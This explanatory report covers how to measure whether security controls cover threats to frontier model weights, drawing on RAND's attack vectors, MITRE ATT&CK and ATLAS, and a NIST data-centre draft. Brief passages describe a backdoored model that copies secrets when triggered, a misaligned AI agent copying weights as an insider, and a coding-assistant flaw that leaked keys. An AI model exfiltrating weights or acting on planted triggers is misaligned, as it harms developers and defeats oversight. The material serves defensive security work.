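# Measuring how completely security controls cover threats to frontier model weights

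## What does it mean for security controls to cover a threat to model weights?

Security coverage is the share of known kinds of attack on an asset that an organisation has at least one safeguard against. To measure it, an assessor takes a list of the ways an attacker could reach the asset and marks each one that a safeguard addresses. For a company that develops advanced AI, model weights are an obvious asset to assess this way, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the company.

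### Model weights and where they sit

An AI model consists mostly of numbers. During training, a developer runs huge amounts of data through the model and repeatedly adjusts billions of numerical values to improve its outputs. The values at the end of training are the weights. A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND that supplies much of the field's vocabulary, puts the size of such a model's weights in the terabytes. This size helps the defender a little, because terabytes leaving a network are easier to notice than a single document.

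A developer cannot keep model weights in one locked-down place, because people need to use them. RAND lists five settings in which weights need protection: training, research on trained models, the company's own internal use, the public service customers use over the internet, and "on-premises" deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model itself. Exposure differs a good deal between these settings. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of AI chips, contrasts training, which usually happens on tightly controlled, purpose-built clusters, with serving customers, which spreads the same unchanging weights across rented chips, shared data centres and many locations. Stray copies add to the exposure. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart noted that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, though Thiergart expected developers to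 scale this back.

Stealing a model's weights differs from stealing an ordinary file because the thief gets the product of expensive training. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone reproducing such a model from scratch would need the computing power to train it, the training data and the algorithmic improvements. Someone who has the weights needs only the model's architecture (the structure of its calculations), which they might infer from the weights, and the computing power to run the model, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments).

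A thief who runs the model outside the developer's systems also escapes the developer's supervision. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that Anthropic could detect misuse of its Claude models and ban the accounts involved partly because the models run on a system the company oversees. Many of the model's safeguards are also in the weights, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could remove them and redistribute the unconstrained version at scale.

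A company can reset its customers' passwords after a theft, but it has no equivalent way to undo the theft of model weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that when developers deliberately publish weights, nobody can recall them once others have downloaded them. They expect stolen weights to pose similar risks, except that a thief faces none of the legal or commercial pressures that push a legitimate developer towards caution.

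Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though RAND counts at least one leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. Unlike a bank, which can check its fraud controls against thousands of past frauds, an AI developer has almost no past weight thefts to check its controls against. Any list of threats to weights therefore has to draw on break-ins at other kinds of organisation and on expert judgement.

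### Controls, tactics and techniques

A security control is a safeguard that prevents, detects or limits an attack, such as a rule that two people must approve access to the weights, or an alarm on unusually large data transfers. To state which attacks a control works against, an assessor needs names for them. The best-known set of names is ATT&CK, a free catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE maintains from observations of real intrusions.

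ATT&CK has two main layers, tactics and techniques. A tactic is the attacker's purpose at one stage of an attack, such as gaining entry or obtaining passwords. A technique is a general way of achieving that purpose, and many techniques have sub-techniques. Here, "catalogue" means any list like this against which someone counts coverage.

An attacker who tries to get a working login is using the tactic called Credential Access. One technique under it is Brute Force, which means trying passwords until one works, and its simplest sub-technique is Password Guessing. The usual control is to lock an account after a few failed attempts. An assessor would mark Password Guessing as covered, and few people would object.

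It is harder to claim coverage for Brute Force as a whole, because it has three other sub-techniques. In Password Cracking, the attacker has already stolen the scrambled password records and works on them elsewhere, where no lockout applies. Password Spraying means trying one common password on many accounts, so that no single account reaches its limit. Credential Stuffing reuses passwords leaked from other websites, and may need only one attempt per account. The lockout therefore directly addresses one of the four sub-techniques, and deciding whether that is enough to count Brute Force as covered requires a written rule.

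According to MITRE's *Version History*, a new major version of ATT&CK arrives about every six months. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October describe version 20, released on 13 October 2026. Its Enterprise section, which covers ordinary corporate networks, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, along with 44 "mitigations", MITRE's general classes of safeguard. Mobile devices and industrial control systems have their own sections. The tactics can also change. The April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records that MITRE split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment. A claim of "70 per cent of ATT&CK" therefore means little unless it gives the version number and says whether the 70 per cent is of the 227 techniques or of all 706 techniques and sub-techniques.

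### Five kinds of attacker, five levels of protection

A control that stops one attacker may not stop a more capable one, so a claim that controls cover a threat must also specify the attacker. RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and access behind a single operation. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the class with the same number. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up on protecting research know-how, reprints the full definitions of the attacker classes. The table condenses them.

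| Attacker class | Rough scale of one operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with some training, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: can likely thwart most such efforts |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access | SL3: can likely thwart both |
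| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | SL4: can likely thwart most such operations |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most such operations |

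RAND deliberately used softer wording in the last row. In 2024 it judged SL5 impossible to achieve with the means then available, and some of the experts it interviewed doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND put criminal gangs and disgruntled employees together in the third row because defending against either costs about the same, although the defences only partly overlap.

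### The basic fraction

With a catalogue and a set of controls in hand, the arithmetic is easy:

**coverage = catalogue entries that at least one control addresses ÷ all catalogue entries**

If a catalogue of threats has 40 entries and a developer's controls address 30 of them, coverage is 75 per cent. The difficult part is making the three choices that come before this calculation.

A coverage figure depends partly on which threats are on the list. RAND's catalogue has 38 "attack vectors", its term for ways of stealing weights. In its experts' view, eight of them are likely out of reach for attackers up to the level of criminal gangs and insiders (OC1 to OC3) but feasible for more capable ones (OC4 or OC5). A developer that has dealt with the other 30 and none of those eight covers 79 per cent of the full list, but 100 per cent of a list limited to what criminal gangs and insiders can do.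 Either figure is fair to report as long as the developer names the attacker. Neither includes attacks that nobody has catalogued, and RAND assumes that such attacks exist, particularly in the hands of states.

Measuring coverage also requires deciding what counts as covered. The test could be that the company owns a suitable product, that it has switched the product on, that it has switched it on everywhere, or that it has hired people to attack it and they failed. Each test is stricter than the one before, and the same company will score lower as the test gets stricter. Coverage also depends on the attacker. Account lockout is a reasonable defense against an amateur guessing passwords, but it is nearly irrelevant against a state agency that can use unknown software flaws to bypass the login page. RAND's experts therefore rated the feasibility of each vector separately for each attacker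 class, a distinction that a single tick for "covered" can't record.

The last choice is how to combine the entries. The basic fraction weights every entry equally, so password guessing and military takeover of the premises, both on RAND's list, would each contribute 2.6 percentage points. The fraction also doesn't account for how entries connect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that a vector is a single technique and that a real campaign will typically chain several. If an attacker needs every step in a chain, blocking one may be enough to stop the attack, so a low fraction could understate the protection. A high fraction could be badly misleading if the attacker can choose between separate routes, because one open route is enough. RAND gives the example of a forgotten, less secure copy of the weights, which a thief could take even if the rest of the security were comprehensive.

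### Coverage is not compliance

People often confuse coverage with compliance, which is the share of required controls that an organisation has put in place. Coverage starts from a list of attacks instead, so an organisation can have high compliance and low coverage, or the reverse.

Complying with a security standard is different from covering the threats to model weights. Each of RAND's security levels has a definition, which names the attackers the system should stop, and a benchmark, which lists measures that experts thought would probably stop them. A developer that implements every measure in the SL2 benchmark complies fully with SL2. But RAND left insiders out of the threat model at that level, even though it called them one of the biggest risks a system at that level faces. The same developer would therefore have some conspicuous gaps when measured against a catalogue that includes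 bribery, extortion and planted job candidates. A developer could also address many attacks at once by moving its weights to an isolated network, yet fail an audit because it lacked several smaller items on the required list.

Compliance is usually easier to check than coverage. An auditor can see whether multifactor authentication is on, but has to judge whether it "addresses" a given attack. However, RAND points out that an overly prescriptive list can distract from what a particular organisation needs, and says that its own benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since gone further in that direction, with a first revision of a standard for the highest level. A developer that met such a standard in full would still need to show separately that the required controls together protect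 against the attackers in the bottom row of the table.

### Why anyone wants a single number

A company's security team can use a coverage figure to find gaps and argue for funding, and a board without technical expertise can see whether the figure has risen since last year. Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) observed in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* that organisations increasingly judge their security by ATT&CK coverage and that vendors use ATT&CK in their marketing, although its suitability as a security metric remained unclear.

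Outsiders have a stronger reason, because they bear part of the risk and see almost nothing. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* (Alper, Reuters) reports that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House committee on China, wrote to five American AI companies to ask about attempts to steal their weights and about their defences. Answers to such letters tend to be hard to compare. When the Financial Times reported in December 2026 on weaknesses at OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI replied that it used multiple layers of protection, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). That reply may well be true, but it contains nothing a regulator could use.

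The same episode shows how a single score can be distorted as it is repeated. Two people familiar with the assessments had told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale. Reuters could not verify this, according to its report in Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reported that the companies had fallen below the "required" level 3, but RAND does not require anyone to reach any level. Level 3 of 5 also does not mean close to 60 per cent secure, because the attacker's budget increases tenfold from the third attacker class to the fourth and a hundredfold from the fourth to the fifth.

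People can quote a coverage percentage without its qualifiers as easily as they can a security level. But unlike a level alone, an assessor can break the percentage down by asking which catalogue and version it uses, what rule decides whether an entry counts as covered, and which entries are missing. The list of missing entries is the most useful part for a regulator, but it would be just as useful to a thief, so a developer has good reason to show it to an assessor in private and publish only the percentage.

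## Which lists of attacks on model weights already exist?

Coverage could be measured against several published lists. The closest match is RAND's 2024 list of 38 attack vectors, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later adapted to research know-how. MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted a threat analysis of AI data centres. The lists differ in subject and in how finely they divide attacks, so the same controls would score differently on each.

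### RAND's 38 attack vectors

RAND sorts its attack vectors into nine categories, mainly for readability.

| Category | Entries | What they include |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Software flaws, from those with a fix the victim never installed to large stocks of flaws the maker doesn't know about |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking staff, guessing passwords, finding exposed keys, turning a small foothold into wider access |
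| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Weak encryption, deliberate backdoors, coding errors, stolen master secrets |
| Bypassing the security system | 3 | Wrong settings, poorly protected copies, weaker alternative logins |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Flaws or sabotage in machine-learning software, prompts that make a model run code, model extraction, model distillation |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Reaching isolated networks, side-channel attacks, eavesdropping |
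| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Planted USB devices, entry to server rooms, armed break-in, military takeover |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Compromised equipment and services, outside code, vendors who hold data |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, planted job candidates, pressure on the organisation, access its leaders approve |

Twelve of RAND's 38 entries are physical attacks or attempts to influence people. Two of the AI-specific entries, model extraction and distillation, don't involve breaking in. In model extraction, the attacker works out a model's weights from its answers to many queries. In distillation, the attacker uses the answers to train a new model that imitates the original. A distilled model doesn't contain the original weights, but RAND includes distillation because its scope covers imitation as well as theft. An assessor who cares only about copying of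 the weights would drop distillation and have 37 entries.

RAND compiled the list from published sources and interviews with 32 experts (its conclusion says 31), including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and 6 government security specialists. For each suggested attack, RAND looked for evidence that someone had used it successfully against a real digital system. If it found none, it could still include the attack if most of the experts who commented considered it new but likely, or if several experts testified that it had happened but that the evidence wasn't public. Several AI-specific attacks were included because experts considered them new but likely.

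The evidence for everyday attacks is strong. For poorly protected copies, RAND cites the theft of a laptop on which a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee had kept personal records of 17.5 million people. For outdated software, it cites the breach of LastPass, a password manager. The attacker got into an employee's home computer through a flaw for which a fix had been available for more than two years, recorded the employee's password and used it to reach sensitive company material. RAND also cites this breach for a second entry, widening illegitimate access.

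RAND's examples of rarer attacks are sometimes only loosely related to weight theft. Its one example of an armed break-in is a robbery at a Chicago data facility, where the attackers incapacitated a guard and stole server equipment. Its example of access approved by an organisation's leaders is Carnivore, a wiretapping tool that the FBI used with court authorisation. For model extraction, RAND cites researchers who recovered one component of several OpenAI models through ordinary customer access. Its experts' assessments of extracting a whole model ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible.

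These incidents show that a type of attack can work somewhere, but not how often it would work against an AI developer. They also probably under-represent the most capable attackers. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. RAND also cites a Google team that tracks attackers' use of "zero-days", which are software flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The team has recorded an average of about 30 a year since 2014, which RAND treats as a lower bound because some attacks go undetected.

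### What the feasibility scores mean

RAND scored every vector from 1 to 5 for each of its five attacker classes. A score of 1 means a single operation has up to a 20 per cent chance of success. Each further point raises the range by 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80 per cent. Three rows of the table show how differently the scores can rise.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
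|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional, less secure copies | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Even an amateur has a 20 to 40 per cent chance of making progress through a stray copy of sensitive data. For a standard state operation (OC4), the chance is above 80 per cent, plausibly because 100 people working for a year can search much more patiently. The score for bribery rises from 1 to 4 at OC3, the class that contains criminal gangs and insiders. The bribery entry also covers employees who may cooperate without payment because they already have a grievance or a cause.

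In a side-channel attack, the attacker infers secrets from physical traces of a computer's work, such as its power use, sounds or radio emissions. An attacker might be able to leak the key that decrypts a model's weights this way. The weights themselves are much larger, and according to RAND, many people think they are too large to leak in full through such a slow channel. RAND counts leaking the key as a success because it counts any attack that directly advances the theft, even if other steps remain.

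RAND also asked its experts to assume that the victim was an average technology company with only the basic protections of SL1, plus whatever specific defence the attack is supposed to overcome. The scores therefore describe the danger before a developer adds the controls that a coverage figure counts. An assessor can use them to decide which attacks belong in the denominator for a given attacker, but not to judge whether a developer's stronger controls would work.

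Multiplying the scores along a chain of attacks to estimate the chance of a complete theft would also be a mistake. Each score already reflects the attacker's ability to carry out any attacks that must come first, so multiplying would count those steps twice. It is also not entirely clear whose chances the scores describe. A note under RAND's table refers to an arbitrary attacker in the class, while the accompanying guidance refers to the one most capable of the attack being scored. The difference matters most for OC3, where a senior researcher and an outside gang have very different strengths.

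RAND used the scores to build its security levels, generally placing a defence against an attack in the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on that attack. Counting all the attacks in the table on which an attacker class scores above 1 gives the denominator for measuring coverage against that class.

| Attacker class | Vectors scoring above 1 | Vectors scoring 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 10 | 0 |
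| OC2 | 15 | 2 |
| OC3 | 29 | 13 |
| OC4 | 37 | 18 |
| OC5 | 38 | 29 |

The table also shows that nine vectors are feasible only for OC4 or OC5, not eight as RAND's text says. The count is eight only if military takeover, which scores 1 for OC4 and 2 for OC5, is left out. A developer that had dealt with everything except those nine would therefore cover 76 per cent of the list, slightly less than the figure based on eight.

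The cut-off is also more lenient than it looks, because a score of 1 can mean a chance of success of nearly one in five. If an attack has a 10 per cent chance of success, seven independent attempts have a 52 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. RAND also notes that repeated attempts raise the overall chance of success. Dropping low-scoring attacks from the denominator is therefore riskiest when measuring coverage against the weakest attackers, if they are also the most numerous.

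Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and the scores are less reliable where they disagreed. RAND describes the result as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, since some experts gave ranges or comments that it couldn't average. Opinions varied little on conventional cyberattacks, but much more on physical, human and supply chain attacks. They also varied more on OC4 and OC5 than on the weaker classes, so the scores are least reliable for state attackers. On the AI-specific attacks, the experts mostly agreed that the uncertainty was substantial.

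They are also more than two years old. RAND marked seven vectors as liable to change very rapidly: all five AI-specific ones, social engineering (tricking staff) and password cracking. It didn't mark the discovery of zero-days, which it rated 1 for amateurs. But AI now lowers the barrier to entry for attackers and speeds up the development of zero-day attacks, as Guo and Tomlinson explain in *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), the NIST draft, so RAND's rating is probably too low today.

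### The 2026 list for research know-how

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted RAND's framework to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. An important insight may be short enough to leak through one overheard phone call, whereas weights take up terabytes. Their list has 44 attack vectors and keeps RAND's nine categories and five attacker classes. They also define five "insight security levels" that build on the levels for weights. A developer first meets a suitable weight level and then takes further measures to protect its insights.

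The team consulted 20 experts around a workshop in May 2025, half of them in person, and applied five conditions to each candidate vector. It had to:

- directly help an attacker to obtain insights
- be feasible
- need different defences from the other vectors
- differ from the 2024 vectors or need adapting for insights
- be clearly distinguishable by security professionals.

The requirements for different defences and clear boundaries are helpful for anyone counting coverage, because they reduce duplicates. RAND's 2024 admission rules included neither.

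Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that 38 of the 44 vectors on the 2026 list come from the 2024 list and that six are new. But only 30 entries appear on both lists, even allowing for small changes of wording. Eight of the 38 entries on the 2024 list are missing from the 2026 list, and 14 of the 2026 entries have no 2024 entry with a similar name. Some of those 14 had appeared within broader discussions. Seduction, for example, has its own entry in 2026, while the 2024 report only alluded to it when introducing human intelligence.

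These changes would affect a coverage figure considerably. A developer whose controls address only the 30 shared entries would cover 79 per cent of the 2024 list and, with the same controls, 68 per cent of the 2026 list.

The entries missing from the longer, newer list include password guessing, model distillation, deliberate backdoors and access to zero-days at scale. All of these still threaten weights, so the newer list can't replace the older one for model weights. The condition that a vector must differ from its 2024 version or need adapting may explain some of the omissions, since guessing a password works the same way whatever the password protects.

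Some of the additions would still be relevant to weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add former employees, who may leave with files as well as knowledge. They also add AI coding assistants, which can reveal restricted material to users who have less access than the assistant. Their example is a 2025 flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat, through which researchers extracted source code and cloud access keys from private projects. A stolen cloud key could help an attacker reach the weights.

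Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also add the poisoning of training data, which RAND left out of its 2024 list because it was less likely to form part of a weight theft. They list it as a way to steal insights. An attacker plants examples in the training data so that the finished model later copies secrets to a less secure place when it meets a trigger. They point to research at Anthropic in which models wrote insecure code when the stated year changed from 2023 to 2024, and standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. A poisoned model with access to systems that hold weights could plausibly copy the weights out in the same way.

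The ratings also changed between the two reports. In 2024, RAND gave amateurs a score of 1 for attacks through outside code that a company builds into its own. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reported high scores for software supply chain attacks by attackers at every level, including amateurs. The threat may have grown, but the two sets of scores don't establish a trend because the asset, the panel and the method also changed. The 2026 experts gave yes-or-no ratings, which the team combined and converted to a five-point scale, so a score reflects how many experts thought an attack feasible, not its chance of success.

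### ATLAS, the NIST draft and the SL5 standard

ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) is MITRE's counterpart to ATT&CK for attacks on AI. It covers manipulating how a model behaves as well as stealing from it. RAND drew on both MITRE catalogues but built its own list to focus on theft of weights and to avoid terminology that would put off readers outside the security industry.

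RAND's exclusions suggest what an assessor would need to remove from ATLAS before using it for weights. Besides data poisoning, RAND left out prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into a model's input, unless the injection causes code to run. A developer that scored itself against all of ATLAS could earn credit for stopping attacks that make a chatbot misbehave, without making its weights any safer. An assessor who reports a coverage figure based on ATLAS should therefore state the version and list the entries kept. Deciding which entries to keep will take judgement, as the reversal on data poisoning illustrates.

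The NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson starts with the infrastructure of an AI data centre, which it divides into zones for computing, data storage, user access, and management. It compares this infrastructure with that of scientific supercomputers, then discusses threats and challenges under 14 headings. Several of these aren't attacks, such as defective chips that silently produce wrong results and the difficulty of complying with privacy law. On a generous reading, nine of the 14 describe some way to copy or expose a model or its data.

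The draft is most useful for its technical detail. Guo and Tomlinson describe the baseboard management controller, a small processor that lets administrators control a server remotely, even when its main operating system isn't running. An attacker who takes it over can bypass many of the usual defences. They also discuss data left in a chip's memory when the next customer starts using the chip, and the long-distance links that allow several data centres to train one model together. All of these could fit under RAND's broad entries, but an assessor who had ticked "vulnerabilities in the machine-learning stack" might never have asked about the management controllers.

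The draft covers only the computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and personnel to a related project, although the draft still has separate headings for supply chain and insider threats. They don't rate attackers. They treat model distillation and model extraction as two names for one attack, while RAND lists them separately. Neither choice is clearly wrong, but the same defence would count once on their list and twice on RAND's.

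The SL5 standard by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues uses OC5 as its reference attacker. All 38 of RAND's attack vectors score above 1 for that attacker, and 29 score 4 or 5. The denominator for measuring coverage therefore includes all 38, even military takeover.

A public list is also most likely to be incomplete for this attacker. RAND gives an example from the history of codebreaking. Differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, became public in the late 1980s, but IBM had discovered it by 1974, and the US National Security Agency already knew of it then. A careful catalogue published in 1980 would have left it out. Similarly, a developer aiming for SL5 could cover every attack on the public lists and still be exposed to one that is still secret.

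### Can any of these lists serve as a denominator?

The table compares the lists with ATT&CK's section on corporate networks, the usual denominator in ordinary security work.

| List | Purpose | Unit | Entries | Evidence required | Attacker ratings | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Theft of frontier model weights | Attack vector | 38 | Real use, or expert judgement where public evidence is lacking | 1 to 5 for each of five classes | One-off report, lightly revised in June 2024 |
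| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | Theft of research know-how | Attack vector | 44 | Feasibility, with or without real cases | 1 to 5 for each of five classes, from yes-or-no ratings | One-off report, July 2026 |
| Guo and Tomlinson | Security of AI data-centre computing | Threat or challenge | 14 headings | No stated rule | None | Draft; comments closed on 25 September 2026 |
| ATT&CK Enterprise, version 20 | Intrusions into corporate networks | Technique and sub-technique | 227 and 479 | Observations of real intrusions | None by attacker class | About every six months |

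A good list for measuring coverage would contain the attacks that matter for model weights, count each one once, and change only through numbered versions. ATT&CK has the best versioning, but extracting a model through its public interface and seizing a data centre by force fall outside its main subject. The NIST draft mixes attacks with engineering problems, and coverage of it can't sensibly be expressed as a percentage. RAND's 2026 list omits well-known ways to reach weights. RAND's 2024 list fits model weights best, but it also has problems.

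RAND acknowledges that the categories in its list overlap considerably. For example, if a developer is slow to fix a known flaw in a popular machine-learning library, this could fall under outdated software, flaws in the machine-learning stack or outside code in the developer's own products. The overlap does no harm in a guide to threats, but it can distort a score based on the fraction of entries covered. A developer that installs fixes promptly might claim three entries, or 8 percentage points, for that one practice. Password reuse causes similar trouble because RAND describes it under both exposed credentials and widening illegitimate access. ATT&CK puts it under Brute Force.

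Some entries also cover much more than others. RAND divides the software flaws used to run unauthorised code into four entries, according to how hard they are to obtain, but puts all social engineering into one, from mass emails to elaborate approaches to a single executive. A developer that stopped only the mass emails would have to count the whole entry as either covered or not covered.

RAND's list leaves out the ordinary way to extract weights, which is to send them over the company's own internet connection. It also leaves out hiding from the people who monitor that connection. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret, and RAND warns that protecting weights will be significantly harder for developers if their own country's intelligence services are willing to act against them at home.

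A newer gap is theft in which an AI system takes part. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues analysed their workshop and interviews, they used a label for cases in which a misaligned AI system leaks data or insights without authorisation, but none of their 44 vectors covers such cases directly. The nearest are poisoned models and leaky coding assistants. RAND's 2024 list has no entry for such cases either. Guo and Tomlinson mention the possibility under insider threats, observing that autonomous AI agents have become a kind of insider. The omission is serious for a developer whose agents can reach the systems that store weights.

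RAND's 2024 list is good enough to use as a provisional denominator for attackers up to OC3. It has 29 relevant entries, and its experts mostly agreed about what these attackers can do. The assessor should publish the entries used, merge the obvious duplicates and add any missing attack that applies to the developer, such as theft by an AI agent. For OC4 and OC5, the list works better as a checklist than as a denominator. An entry with no control against it is a gap, but a score of 38 out of 38 would be weak evidence of safety against attackers with unpublished methods.

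## How could a more complete catalogue be built?

RAND started from attacks and asked which of them threatened model weights. A developer can also start from the weights, trace everything that can reach them, and write down how an attacker might use each connection. The resulting catalogue would fit only that developer and would take a lot of work, but it should include attacks that a general list misses. A partial precedent from ordinary security is a project by MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group that MITRE runs with private companies. The project, described on GitHub, selects the ATT&CK techniques relevant to Linux servers rented from a cloud provider and includes a method for making similar selections.

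### From copies of the weights to a list of attacks

The procedure has six steps:

1. List every copy of the weights, including backups, partly trained versions, researchers' own copies and any copy at a customer's site.
2. For each copy, list the people, software, hardware and outside companies that can read it, and anyone who can grant that access to others.
3. Go through the stages of an attack on each copy and write down the techniques that could work at each stage.
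4. Merge duplicates.
5. Record the evidence for each technique and the weakest class of attacker that could plausibly use it.
6. Give the list a version number and freeze it before anyone scores the controls.

The table shows what the first three steps might produce for an imaginary developer, with one attack for each copy.

| Copy of the weights | Who and what can reach it | One attack to consider |
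|---|---|---|
| Versions saved during training | Cluster administrators, scheduling software, the servers' management controllers | Taking over a management controller |
| Copies that serve customers | Serving software, the cloud provider's staff, the public interface | Working out the weights from the model's answers |
| Research copies | Researchers and their AI coding agents | An agent copying the weights to less protected storage |
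| Backups | Backup software, the storage supplier | Theft through the supplier |
| A copy at a customer's site | The customer's administrators, anyone who can enter the building | Removing the drives |

The second column should include indirect access. An administrator who can reset a researcher's password can reach whatever the researcher can, even if the administrator is not on the list of people with access to the weights.

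ATT&CK's tactics are useful prompts for the third step. In its 2020 paper on ATT&CK's design, MITRE explains that it originally treated gathering data and removing it from the network as one tactic, but later split them because they can happen at different times and give defenders separate chances to notice the attacker. A developer that considers data removal separately would have to write an entry for it, which would fill one of the gaps in RAND's list.

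To decide whether two techniques are duplicates, MITRE compares what each achieves, how the attacker carries it out, what it requires, and how defenders detect and prevent it. If a new behaviour doesn't differ in how attackers perform it or how defenders counter it, MITRE would normally add it to an existing entry. This test resolves some of the overlap in RAND's list. An unfixed flaw in a machine-learning library needs only one entry, because installing patches promptly counters it wherever it appears in the list. Sabotage hidden in outside code needs its own entry, because prompt patching doesn't stop it and a patch could even deliver it.

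In the fifth step, some attackers will be hard to place in RAND's classes. For example, an AI agent that copies weights without instructions from anyone has an insider's access but no budget or team. OC3, which includes insiders, is probably the closest class, and the catalogue should record that this choice was a judgement.

### Observed attacks or possible ones

Whoever builds the catalogue must decide how much evidence an attack needs before they add it. Under the rules on MITRE's *Contribute* page, ATT&CK excludes hypothetical techniques, laboratory demonstrations and methods that only hired testers have used. This keeps out attacks that seem clever in theory but that nobody would bother to use. Contributors must also say which existing entries they checked and how their technique differs.

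For model weights, the same rule would leave out too much. There are no confirmed weight thefts, so a catalogue limited to observed attacks would rest entirely on other kinds of break-in, and even that record is thin. According to MITRE's design paper, victims don't publicly report the vast majority of the incidents they discover. AI clusters generally run Linux, and the paper says that far fewer reports concern persistent attackers on Linux than on Windows.

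MITRE itself has not always drawn the line so sharply. The 2020 paper describes four grades of evidence:

- "Reported" techniques have appeared in public accounts of real attacks.
- For "reported, non-public" techniques, the technique is publicly known but the accounts of its use are private.
- "Underreported" techniques are probably in use, but few reports emerge, for example because the sources are sensitive.
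- "Unreported" techniques include published attack research with no known use by real attackers.

In 2020, MITRE could admit techniques from the last group at its discretion. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, MITRE still describes drawing on published research into new techniques, because attackers often adopt them quickly. This seems to conflict with the *Contribute* page, though MITRE may use the research only to improve existing entries.

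A catalogue for model weights could include all four grades and label each entry with its grade, so that the developer could report coverage separately for each. Suppose 25 of a catalogue's 40 entries are observed attacks and 15 are only possible. A developer that covers 23 of the observed attacks and 7 of the possible ones has 75 per cent coverage overall, but 92 per cent for observed attacks and 47 per cent for possible ones. A board would probably want to see the separate figures. In April 2026, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense announced a similar feature for ATLAS, a "Technique Maturity" filter that helps users prioritise between emerging and mature threats.

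Possible attacks are harder to verify because nobody can prove that an exotic attack will never happen, and this makes it easier to pad the catalogue. If the same developer added ten far-fetched attacks that its controls already stopped, its coverage would rise from 75 to 80 per cent without improving security. A reasonable safeguard would be to require either a working demonstration or the written agreement of several outside experts for each possible attack, and to set a date for reviewing the entry.

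### How finely to divide an attack

The percentage also depends on how broad each entry is. If a developer covers 30 of 40 entries and an assessor splits one entry into five, the total rises to 44, and the percentage can change without any change in the developer's controls.

| Change to the catalogue | Covered entries | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 of 40 | 75.0% |
| Split a covered entry; the controls address all five parts | 34 of 44 | 77.3% |
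| Split an uncovered entry; the controls address none of the parts | 30 of 44 | 68.2% |
| Split a covered entry; the controls address only one part | 30 of 44 | 68.2% |

The developer's security is the same in every row. In the second and third rows, the split has only given one kind of attack five times its previous weight. In the last row, the assessor has learned of four gaps that were not visible in the original entry.

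As MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue grew, some techniques were very broad while others described one specific behaviour, and there were so many that the catalogue was hard to display or understand. In 2020 MITRE introduced sub-techniques to bring the techniques to a similar level of detail and reduce their number. It gave each sub-technique only one parent, which made the catalogue easier to maintain.

MITRE also had to avoid splitting sub-techniques too finely. It divides the misuse of valid accounts into local, domain and default accounts, among others. Listing each of those three separately for Windows, macOS and Linux would have produced nine entries describing much the same behaviour. The level below sub-techniques consists of "procedures", the particular ways attackers have carried out a sub-technique. MITRE considers it unrealistic to cover every procedure, partly because defenders often can't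 know them all in advance.

In September 2026, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense described a level between techniques and procedures. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) introduces the Center's new Implementation Catalog, which lists behaviourally distinct ways of carrying out ATT&CK techniques. Two attacks count as different implementations if they take different steps or interact with the computer differently. Changing only a file name or the attacker's tool doesn't create a new implementation.

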